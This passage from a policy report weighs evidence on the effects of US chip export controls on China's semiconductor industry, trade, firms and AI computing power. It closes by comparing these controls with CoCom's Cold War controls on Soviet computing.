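Each term is the percentage change in exports after a rule took effect. Suppose exports of controlled chips to China fall by 30 per cent and those to other countries fall by 5 per cent, while exports of uncontrolled goods to China fall by 10 per cent and those to other countries stay the same. The effect is (−30 + 5) − (−10 − 0), or −15 percentage points. The subtraction removes any worldwide fall in exports of those chips and any general decline in trade with China.

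The study's preferred estimate is that American chip exports to China fell by about 22 per cent, with a margin of error from no change to a fall of 39 per cent. A second method, which gives small trade flows as much weight as large ones, put the fall at 36 per cent. The study found no clear effect on American exports of machines. But machine exports to China from the other economies rose by 66 per cent, or about $11.5 billion a year. They rose by 139 per cent from the European Union, 94 per cent from Singapore and 65 per cent from Japan. Taiwan was the only economy whose exports of both chips and machines fell.

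These figures support the critics' complaint that American rules sent business to foreign competitors without reducing China's overall supply of machines. However, the trade codes do not distinguish advanced lithography machines from older ones, so China could have bought more machines while losing access to the best. Chinese factories were also stocking up before the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect, and Beijing was subsidising new factories. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of products, the 66 per cent increase fell to about 37 per cent.

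Some of the "foreign" machines were probably made by American companies in factories abroad. Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, compared the three largest American toolmakers' sales to China with exports of such machines from the United States. Sales were 1.6 times exports in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. KLA and Applied Materials have factories in Singapore, and Lam Research's largest factory is in Malaysia. The fall in recorded American exports therefore overstates what these companies lost, though American workers may have lost more than shareholders did.

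### American companies

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues measured what happened to American suppliers when BIS put one of their Chinese customers on a restricted list. They examined 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, which affected 156 suppliers. The suppliers' shares fell 2.5 per cent more than market movements predicted, a loss of about $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in all.

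They also compared the suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. Affected suppliers cut ties with many Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps fearing that these customers would pass goods on. Three years later, the suppliers had not replaced the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries. Their revenue, profits and employment fell, but investment did not fall significantly.

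This is good evidence that listings cost American suppliers money. It is weaker evidence about the AI chip controls, because the study covers every industry and nearly all the events came before October 2022. A fall in share prices also reflects the losses investors expected, which may differ from the companies' actual losses.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* is closer to the subject but has a weaker comparison. It sorts 30 American and allied chip companies into affected and unaffected groups based on what managers told investors. Between the two years before the October 2022 controls and the two years after, research spending rose by 68 per cent at affected companies and 27 per cent at unaffected ones. After the United States added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, both groups raised research spending by about 30 per cent, while patent filings rose by 21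 per cent at affected companies and 12 per cent at the others. Patent offices had not yet published enough applications to repeat the count for the 2022 controls.

Defenders of the controls can fairly say that they did not stop the American industry from investing. But the companies that lost Chinese sales in 2022 were often the ones selling AI chips, or the machines to make them, just as demand for AI took off. Nvidia could lose much of its Chinese business and still have far more to spend on research. The study cannot show whether Nvidia would have spent more if it had kept those sales. The 30 companies also come from a share index as it stood in September 2024, so any that had done badly enough to drop out before then are missing.

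Critics sometimes cite much larger losses. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimated that American firms could lose $77 billion of chip sales in a single year, but it modeled a complete break with China rather than measuring the effect of the existing rules. Critics have a better argument about toolmakers, which can't easily find other buyers and may never win back a Chinese factory that has switched to a local supplier.

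### Chinese companies and their patents

Being put on the Entity List seems to have shrunk many Chinese companies. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared the accounts of companies on the list with those of similar companies that BIS had not added, or had not yet added, between 2012 and 2024. It found that listing cut revenue by 58 per cent, total assets by 36 per cent and employment by 33 per cent. These figures imply that revenue per worker fell by about 37 per cent, a crude sign of lower productivity. It found no significant effect on solvency, which suggests that the companies shrank but did not go bankrupt.

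The study covers only 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese companies because the rest lacked enough data, including three years of accounts after listing. That requirement excludes companies that closed soon after listing and nearly all those that BIS has listed since 2023. The researchers also could not see whether companies had moved business to new affiliates. When Huawei sold Honor in 2020, for example, Huawei's revenue fell but the phones stayed on the market. The study is fairly strong evidence that listing hurt the named company, but weaker evidence that China lost the same amount of production.

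Patent studies differ even on the direction of the effect. The critics' best statistical evidence is *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which examines a 2007 rule that restricted American exports with military uses. BIS first proposed to control 77 products, then dropped 18. The economists compared Chinese companies that had imported the controlled products with those that had imported only the dropped ones.

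Imports of controlled products from all countries fell by 55 per cent, so buyers did not simply switch to other foreign suppliers. The buyers' research spending rose by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent. Chinese suppliers of the controlled products filed more than four times as many patents related to those products. But BIS had chosen which products to drop partly by their military importance and whether other countries sold them, so the two groups differed from the start. The 2007 rule was also much narrower than today's controls. Chinese companies that wanted to invent substitutes could still buy most American machines and hire American engineers.

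*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that being placed on the Entity List reduced companies' patent applications by 9.9 per cent, or 14 per cent after adjusting for how often other patents cited them. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, by Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), studied companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and found that being placed on the Entity List increased their patent applications and research spending.

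The results may conflict because companies that lose the help of American colleagues may invent less, while companies that can now profit from selling their own versions of American parts may invent more. Companies may also change where they file patents. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that Chinese patent applications in the United States fell by 9 to 40 per cent in restricted fields, compared with applications at the European and international patent offices. A company that expects to sell less in America has less reason to patent there, even if it invents as much as before.

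None of these patent studies covers enough time after October 2022 to test the main chip controls. Patents are also a poor measure of what those controls were meant to limit, since SMIC could file thousands of them without improving its yield.

### How far Chinese chipmaking has fallen behind

Physical evidence is better for advanced chips. SMIC's latest process, N+3, has about the same transistor density as TSMC's N6 from 2020. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports that N+3 is 38 per cent less dense than Intel's 18A, despite having finer wires in places. *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026) reports that N+3 also falls short of modern processes in performance and efficiency.

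The change in SMIC's lag behind TSMC is better evidence of the controls' effect than the size of the lag. SMIC began volume production at 14 nm in 2019, about four years after TSMC's similar 16 nm process. It was making 7 nm chips in 2021, three years after TSMC, and sold chips made on its N+3 process in late 2025, five years after TSMC's N6. The lag shrank while SMIC was using machines it had already bought, then grew. These are only three comparisons, and they leave out cost and yield, on which SMIC would look worse.

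AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that with EUV machines, SMIC could have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC. SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if the Dutch government, under American pressure, had not blocked the sale, and it would probably have bought many more with state support. Second place is a guess, since Samsung and Intel have EUV machines and still trail TSMC. But SMIC would almost certainly have made advanced chips more cheaply with EUV than by passing each wafer through older machines repeatedly.

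Critics can reply that China has still moved beyond 14 nm chips and now has an EUV prototype. The controls made advanced production slower and more expensive but did not set a fixed limit on how advanced China's chips could become.

The evidence that a control can limit output is clearer for memory. The rush of HBM shipments before the December 2024 controls took full effect shows that both seller and buyer were willing to trade, so there is little doubt that they would have continued without the rule. Chinese suppliers have not made up the shortfall. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were already making HBM2, an older generation, and planned to ship HBM3 by 2026. But in November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume.

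The gap may not last. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), a September article in the state-run Global Times, reported that ChangXin had begun mass production on its fifth-generation memory platform. The two chips ChangXin announced were a type used mainly in phones and laptops. Better memory dies would also help ChangXin make HBM, but it would still have to stack them reliably.

### The dispute over self-sufficiency

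The most serious criticism of the controls is that they helped China build the industry they were meant to hold back. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell make this case in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The Chinese government had long urged the country's chip factories to buy Chinese machines, but they preferred foreign ones, which worked better. Buying Chinese machines became a sensible precaution once the US government could cut off foreign supplies at any time. Chinese machine makers had 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls, 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025.

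Allen, writing at the same think tank about a year earlier, argued that China would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. A 2015 government roadmap already called for Chinese immersion lithography machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly after 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021. China also came to dominate solar panels without American export controls. In Allen's view, the controls made Chinese companies more eager to replace foreign machines but also took away the foreign parts and expert help they needed to do it.

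Chinese toolmakers' sales have grown, but their rising market share is less conclusive evidence of progress. Foreign sales were unusually high in 2023 and 2024, so part of the later rise in the Chinese share could be an effect of stockpiling. Suppose Chinese toolmakers sell $6 billion of machines in each of two years, while foreign companies sell $34 billion in the first year, because of stockpiling, and $18 billion in the second. The Chinese share rises from 15 to 25 per cent even though Chinese sales stay the same.

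Shivakumar and colleagues also write that 35 per cent exceeds Beijing's 2025 target of 30 per cent. But the 35 per cent covers the whole market, while the target in the roadmap that Allen cites was for machines used at 20 to 14 nm, and they think the gains were probably in machines for older chips. China missed its target for immersion lithography, because series production began only in 2026. Domestic factories supplied only about 30 per cent of the chips China used in 2025, against a target of 70 per cent.

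In 2019 the Chinese memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, working to remove American technology from its production. No significant American controls applied to the company at the time, and fear of future controls was enough to prompt the work. This supports the critics' account of why Chinese buyers changed their behaviour. It also helps the controls' defenders, because it means that lifting the controls now would not bring the old trade back, since YMTC could not trust Washington not to reimpose them.

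The controls probably sped up the switch to Chinese machines at older nodes, where those machines were already usable. There is much less evidence that the controls sped up the most advanced production, where Chinese chipmakers may want local EUV machines but no Chinese company can supply them.

### How much computing power China can use

Chinese developers can get computing power in four ways:

*total access = domestic output + lawful imports + diverted chips + remote access*

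An analyst has to adjust the count from each source for the speed of the chips and include all the chips still in use, not just one year's deliveries. Each chip should count only once, even if one Chinese company owns it in Malaysia and rents it to another. A control on one source can also push buyers to another source. When BIS stopped a company from importing H100s, it could still rent them abroad, so the fall in imports overstated the computing power it lost.

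Huawei's expected output for 2026 is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of H200 sales would add about 48,000 chips, and the estimated $11 billion of diverted hardware would add about 220,000. Rented chips are the hardest to count, but the alarm among data-centre operators in November suggests there were many.

Rhodium Group's projections of the gap between American and Chinese computing power combine these sources. In the strict scenario, Washington enforces controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, which doubles the gap in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. In the transactional scenario, Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud providers, and the gap peaks at 7 times in 2027 before narrowing.

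If American computing power totals 100 units, Chinese firms have about 17 units when the gap is 6 times and about 8 when it is 12 times. Unless the withheld chips go to American data centres and raise the American total, Rhodium Group's projection implies that about half of China's computing power in 2027 would come from rented chips, smuggled chips and H200s. Enforcement would achieve less if these sources are smaller than Rhodium Group assumes.

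The same conversion for 2030 gives:

| Policy | Slow growth in Chinese chip output | Fast growth in Chinese chip output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict enforcement | 6 units (gap of 17 times) | 20 units (5 times) |
| Transactional | 20 units (5 times) | 33 units (3 times) |

Strict enforcement removes 13 or 14 units whether Chinese production grows quickly or slowly. It looks far more effective when production grows slowly only because the same loss is a larger share of a smaller total. These figures are approximate because the published ratios are rounded.

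The table also shows why the dispute over self-sufficiency matters. If Chinese production grows at the same speed under either policy, strict enforcement widens the gap. But if strict enforcement caused production to grow quickly instead of slowly, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Critics who believe this can accept all the projection's numbers and still oppose the controls.

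Defenders of tight controls would point to 2027, when enforcement produces a larger gap before Chinese factories can respond. That early lead could be decisive if AI systems soon do most of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Rhodium Group reports that Anthropic and many other supporters of tight controls make this argument, while Jensen Huang and others consider such systems another step in normal development. Rhodium expects an outcome between its two scenarios, because rivalries in the White House and fear of Chinese retaliation will probably keep Washington from following either policy fully.

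The controls also seem to have limited what China can sell abroad. AI Frontiers found in July 2025 that Chinese cloud companies had built almost no AI infrastructure outside China with Chinese chips. The only example was a plan to install 3,000 Huawei Ascends in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government then withdrew. But the article relied on Lutnick's figure of 200,000 Huawei chips for that year, about a quarter of the later count, so it probably understated China's chip production.

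### What Chinese executives say about chips

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has complained more than once about chip shortages. In early 2025 Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, said a shortage of advanced chips could slow AI adoption by raising costs or limiting capacity. Yet in mid-2026 the best Chinese models that anyone could test were only about four to eight months behind the best American ones.

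Executives may have their own reasons to complain about a chip shortage. A developer can use it to excuse a late model, ask Beijing for help or make its achievements look more impressive. A cloud company can use it to justify higher prices. But a Chinese executive who mainly wanted Washington to lift the controls would do better to say that they had no effect, whereas Liang's complaint implied that they hurt.

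Companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. DeepSeek restricted access to its paid service after R1 became popular in early 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to serve everyone. It had also worked hard to get around the slow links between its H800s. Other companies rented chips abroad or bought them from smugglers, which would make little sense if good chips were plentiful at home.

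AI Frontiers also cites reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may have been idle, but there could still have been a shortage. State-owned companies had filled many data centres with chips and managed them badly, and a developer that needs thousands of fast, well-connected chips in one place can make little use of a few hundred slow ones in each of several cities.

A country can be short of chips and still have models only slightly behind its rivals' because training the final model is only part of the work. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which a company could find even during a shortage. A company needs many more to test ideas beforehand and to serve millions of users afterwards. Test scores measure the finished model, not abandoned experiments or customers waiting for access.

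Matching a result also takes less computing power than reaching it first. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, a developer that reaches it eight months after the leader needs about half as much. On the same assumption, a developer with a sixth of the leader's computing power would be about 20 months behind. The measured gap is much smaller, so Chinese developers must have made up the difference in other ways, such as putting most of their chips into one model, using published research or copying the answers of American models.

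*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 relied on export-compliant H800s. The models show what a good Chinese team could do with American chips that Washington had failed to restrict, but not what it could have done with Chinese chips alone. DeepSeek's success is therefore not proof that the controls failed, though it is often cited as such.

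There is also almost no baseline. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the first broad controls, so nobody can measure how far behind Chinese chatbots were before then. Defenders can argue that China, with its many engineers and large companies, would have caught up by now without the controls. Critics can answer that Sullivan wanted as large a lead as possible, and that after four years the lead in released models is less than a year. The critics are right about the result, but we cannot infer from it how much smaller the lead would have been without the controls.

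The table gives a judgement for each outcome. The confidence ratings apply to the direction of the effect, and are lower for its size.

| Outcome | Best evidence | Direction | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American chip exports to China | Trade comparison by Bonnet and colleagues | Down | Moderate |
| Other countries' sales of chipmaking machines to China | The same comparison | Up, partly from stockpiling | Moderate |
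| American suppliers of restricted companies | Company accounts and share prices studied by Crosignani and colleagues | Worse off | High |
| Research spending by American and allied chip companies | CSIS study of 30 companies | No visible fall | Low |
| Chinese companies on the Entity List | Accounts studied by Albertson and colleagues | Smaller | Moderate |
| Chinese innovation | Patent studies by Liu and colleagues and Cao and colleagues | Unclear | Low |
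| Advanced Chinese chipmaking | Teardowns, and the blocked EUV sale | Slowed | High |
| Chinese HBM supply | Stockpiling before the 2024 rule and shortages after it | Reduced | High |
| Use of Chinese machines for older chips | Market shares and buyers' behaviour | Sped up | Moderate |
| China's total computing power | Estimates of each source, and projections by Rhodium Group | Reduced so far, uncertain by 2030 | Moderate |
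| Quality of released Chinese AI models | Government tests | Little visible slowing | Low |
| Chinese companies' capacity to serve AI users | Executives' statements and DeepSeek's limits on access | Reduced | Moderate |

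## What the Cold War record shows about such assessments

Analysts can't yet check their estimates of Chinese chipmaking against Chinese records, but they can come close to doing so for the Soviet Union. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members met in Paris to agree on which goods, including computers and machine tools, to keep from the Soviet bloc. The CIA has since declassified many of its papers on Soviet computing, and a KGB officer gave France thousands of documents about what Soviet spies were trying to get.

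### How the CIA measured the Soviet lag

One of the most detailed estimates is *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a formerly secret CIA paper. CIA analysts compared the dates when American and Soviet customers first received civilian products that did the same job. This was easier because Soviet engineers had modelled many, and probably most, of their microprocessors on American ones, so an analyst who recognised the original knew when it had come out. The Soviet K1804 chip, for example, appeared in 1981, six years after the American chip it was modelled on, the AMD 2901.

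The analysts found most of these products in Soviet catalogues, technical journals and sales brochures, and at trade fairs in Leipzig and Budapest. Emigrants described uses of the Elbrus, the most ambitious Soviet computer. The analysts estimated that factories built five to ten a year, based on Soviet scientists' remarks and the machine's size. They had less physical evidence. An American firm that received a Soviet K587 chip in 1978 concluded that its makers could design microprocessors, not only copy them.

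The analysts admitted that some of this evidence was poor. They had not confirmed any of the published specifications of the Ryad-2, a Soviet-bloc copy of IBM's large computers, on an actual machine, and they thought the figures were too favorable. They were also unsure whether one chip on their list, the K555, was a microprocessor. A Soviet publication had called it one in 1977, but a 1984 catalogue matched it to an American product family that contained no microprocessors.

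| Product | American lead, by date of first delivery |
| --- | --- |
| Memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| Minicomputers (mid-sized machines) | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes (large office machines) | 7–8 years |
| Magnetic disks | About 10 years |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |

First deliveries made the Soviet industry look better than it was, because a factory can deliver one machine long before it can supply every customer. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or between 60,000 and 600,000 microprocessors. For mainframes, it thought that ordinary Soviet users were about four years further behind than first deliveries suggested, given the quantity, quality and value for money of the machines, for a total gap of 11 or 12 years.

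### How well the estimates stood up

Other official estimates of the gap varied widely. A 1983 National Intelligence Estimate, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put Soviet technology for future weapons about five years behind the West, but up to 15 years behind in some areas of computing. Experts disagreed even more about the 1970s. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, 2025) cites a 1978 description by Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export control work, of an American lead in electronics of two to five years. It also cites a Defense Department calculation from the 1980s that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s.

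The best check from the Soviet side is the judgement of Roald Sagdeev, who had been Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser. Weiss's *Duping the Soviets* reports that Sagdeev wrote in 1994 that Soviet computers and microelectronics had been 15 years behind. This is only one insider's judgement, but it is much closer to the CIA's adjusted figure for mainframes than to its estimate of a four-to-six-year lag for microprocessors.

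The CIA also expected the Soviet Union to fall further behind during the 1980s, and later historians largely support its reasoning. Lind and Mastanduno cite Chris Miller's history of the chip industry, which argues that copying ensured that Soviet engineers stayed behind. By the time they had reproduced a Western production line, Western companies had moved on. The CIA seems to have been right about the trend, but its headline figures probably understated the gap.

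### The Farewell documents

American agencies knew much less about how the Soviet Union obtained Western technology. In the early 1970s nobody had asked them to collect intelligence on the subject, and they had few or no sources. Gus Weiss, who worked on technology policy at the White House, recalled that officials rejected warnings of an organised campaign because there was no evidence of one.

The evidence came in 1981 from Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated stolen technology for the KGB and volunteered to help the DST, the French counter-espionage service. The DST called him "Farewell". He photographed about 4,000 documents before his arrest in 1982. They listed what Soviet collectors had obtained and what they still wanted, and named more than 200 KGB officers stationed in the West. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981.

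The CIA's first public report on Soviet acquisitions of technology, published in April 1982, warned that they threatened American security. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) summarised the report's forecast that Moscow would seek more computers, microelectronics, lasers and radars. In September 1985 the Pentagon published a far more detailed update without naming its author. But Robert Gates, then head of analysis at the CIA, told recipients in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985) that they might "find the graphics and style familiar".

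According to the update, designers in 12 Soviet industries sent requests to the Military Industrial Commission, which ranked them, set a maximum price and chose who would collect each item. For example, the commission allowed up to 4.5 million rubles for an American machine that tested memory chips, and assigned the KGB and the trade ministry to get it. They did, and Soviet engineers copied its design. Between 1976 and 1980, collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests and brought in over 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 technical documents.

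According to the update, collectors met about a third of the requests each year. Weiss, who read the Farewell documents, put the KGB's success rate at two thirds to three quarters. Both figures could be right if unmet requests stayed on the list. Collectors who met a third of the remaining requests each year would have met about 70 per cent of the original ones after three years.

According to the update, the low annual rate strongly suggested that Western security measures, including export controls, were having an effect. But about 70 per cent of the acquisitions that Soviet officials considered most significant were probably classified, export-controlled or otherwise restricted. The measures evidently slowed collectors but didn't stop them. The unmet requests don't show how much of the delay export controls caused, since good security at an American laboratory could also have stopped a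 spy.

### Why a list of thefts does not measure the gain

Soviet engineers used only about half of the acquired equipment and a fifth of the acquired documents in military research. Officials rated 5 to 10 per cent of the fulfilled requests as the most significant. The CIA later used the Farewell lists to supply faulty products, so some acquisitions did harm. Weiss wrote that doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment.

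Soviet ministries estimated that Western technology saved them 1.4 billion rubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980. Managers had reasons to exaggerate the savings, although American analysts thought the total was conservative. Even an exact figure for avoided research wouldn't show how much Soviet weapons improved. Soviet officials also said that documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar had saved them five years, but that estimate depended on a guess about how long their engineers would have taken without the documents.

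The 1985 update stated that Western technology was helping more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year. Six months earlier, the CIA had written that it knew of no specific Soviet weapon that contained a Soviet microprocessor. The two statements are compatible, because research comes years before a finished weapon and simpler copied chips were already in use. But they show that a count of projects that benefited can differ greatly from the evidence about weapons.

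A panel of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the controls in its 1987 report *Balancing the National Interest*. The panel reported that intelligence agencies could be certain that Western technology had substantially helped the Soviet military only in rare cases, such as when they found a Western part or a copy of one in a Soviet weapon. It thought that losing a few items usually did little harm, except when they were "keystone" equipment, which a factory can use to make many other things.

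One sale could therefore matter more than thousands of documents. In the 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machines. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines much harder for NATO to track.

### The 1987 review of costs and benefits

The panel, led by the former Air Force chief Lew Allen, supported export controls in principle but thought the American ones covered too much. Most of the benefit came from a narrow range of goods, including very fast computers and machines for making dense chips. The panel found that Soviet dual-use technology was generally five to ten years behind the West's and not catching up.

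The National Academies' *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* reports that the panel asked the Defense Department why simple products such as some memory chips were still controlled, but received no answer. The law required officials to lift controls on goods that were freely available abroad. In four years the responsible office had completed 20 assessments, and only three had led to even a preliminary decision to lift a control.

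The panel estimated that American companies lost $9.3 billion in sales in 1985 because of the controls, and that the economy lost 188,000 jobs, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. Much of the loss was probably in trade with friendly countries, since the Soviet bloc bought less than 1 per cent of American exports. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of export controls, denounced the review.

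Supporters of strict controls had a larger figure. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cites a 1985 Pentagon estimate that Soviet acquisitions cost Western defence budgets $20 billion to $50 billion a year. But that was the cost of technology the Soviet Union obtained despite the controls. The benefit of the controls depends on how much more it would have obtained without them. If the cost would have risen from $20 billion to $30 billion, the controls saved $10 billion, slightly more than the lost sales, but if it would have risen to only $22 billion, they saved $2 billion. Lost sales also overstate the cost to the economy, because workers and factories can make other things.

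The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* overstated the panel's findings by saying it had found no significant improvement in national security. The panel reported evidence that controls slowed Soviet collectors and raised their costs, and Allen said it was not recommending sending more technology east, except perhaps at the low end.

### Export controls or the Soviet system

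The CIA's 1985 paper listed nine reasons for the Soviet lag in computing, and Western export controls were not among them. Planners could not adapt quickly when a design changed, so new products often lacked critical parts. Managers gained little from taking risks and sacrificed quality to meet production quotas. Secrecy led different institutes to repeat the same work. Officials restricted access to computers because they feared people would use them against the state.

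Even when the Soviet Union obtained foreign technology, it did not always manage to use it well. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory it had sold to the Soviet Union, in Yerevan, for making plated-wire memory, a type that withstands radiation. The factory could make 120 million bits of memory a year, so it should have made 180 million in its first 18 months, but it made fewer than eight million, or less than 5 per cent. The CIA's source blamed poor Soviet metals, not the Japanese machines. The technology was also out of date, since the Japanese company stopped making this type of memory the same year it handed over the factory.

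This example covers only one factory, and export controls still had some use despite Soviet weaknesses. A country whose toolmakers produce poor machines needs foreign ones more. The CIA thought the Soviet Union could still narrow particular gaps, at least for a time, by buying complete factories or detailed production know-how, which is an argument for controlling those sales.

Supercomputers are probably the best case for the controls. In 1974 President Nixon barred sales of the most powerful computers to communist countries. Soviet spies never obtained a design for a supercomputer, according to Weiss, and Soviet engineers could not build one themselves. Weiss had led the study behind Nixon's decision, so he had reason to think well of it, but his account fits the CIA's assessment. The ban kept out American machines, and Soviet industry was too weak to replace them.

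Lind and Mastanduno also cite the economist Philip Hanson, who concluded in 1981 that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. They think the Soviet economy was perhaps the more important cause of the lag. The evidence supports that ranking, but nobody has worked out how many years of the lag each caused.

### Where the comparison with China fails

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom for the controls on China: lists of controlled goods grow, the target country finds ways around the controls, and allies disagree over enforcement. In the 1980s the Pentagon still wanted to control personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, but European governments told the companies to honour their contracts. Lind and Mastanduno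 therefore advise Washington to keep its controls narrow and not to set up a new CoCom, because it would force countries such as South Korea to choose sides.

Lind and Mastanduno's warning about growing control lists is well supported, but a longer list is not always a mistake. BIS had to widen its chip rules in October 2023 to cover Nvidia's A800 and H800. They also overstate how far China has overcome the controls. They write that SMIC has made 5 nm chips, but TechInsights later found that SMIC's newest process was well short of TSMC's 5 nm.

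China is much better placed to withstand export controls than the Soviet Union was. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most a tenth of CoCom countries' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Those countries lose more by restricting sales to China than CoCom countries lost by restricting sales to the Soviet bloc, and Beijing can retaliate by withholding minerals that their factories need.

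China also has commercial chip companies with millions of customers. American chipmakers told the CIA's analysts that high volumes helped them improve yields, because faults in the process showed up quickly. Soviet factories made too few chips to learn this way. SMIC can learn from making processors for Huawei's phones, so an analyst who expected it to stagnate as Soviet factories did would probably underestimate it.

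AI moves much faster than Soviet computing did. The CIA's 1985 paper used information available in November 1984 and came out the following March. That four-month gap hardly mattered when the Soviet lag was several years, but in mid-2026 the smallest estimates of China's lag in AI models were also four months. The faster pace could also make export controls more valuable, because a one-year delay now covers several generations of models.

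CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once, while Washington now negotiates with one allied government at a time. The resulting delays gave Chinese factories time to stockpile Dutch and Japanese machines. But coordination through CoCom did not make controls on ordinary computers work. By 1988 these computers had become commodities with many suppliers, and a follow-up study by the National Academy of Sciences judged broad restrictions on them unsuccessful (Markoff, 1988, *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*). To keep EUV machines out of China, by contrast, Washington needs only the Dutch government's cooperation.
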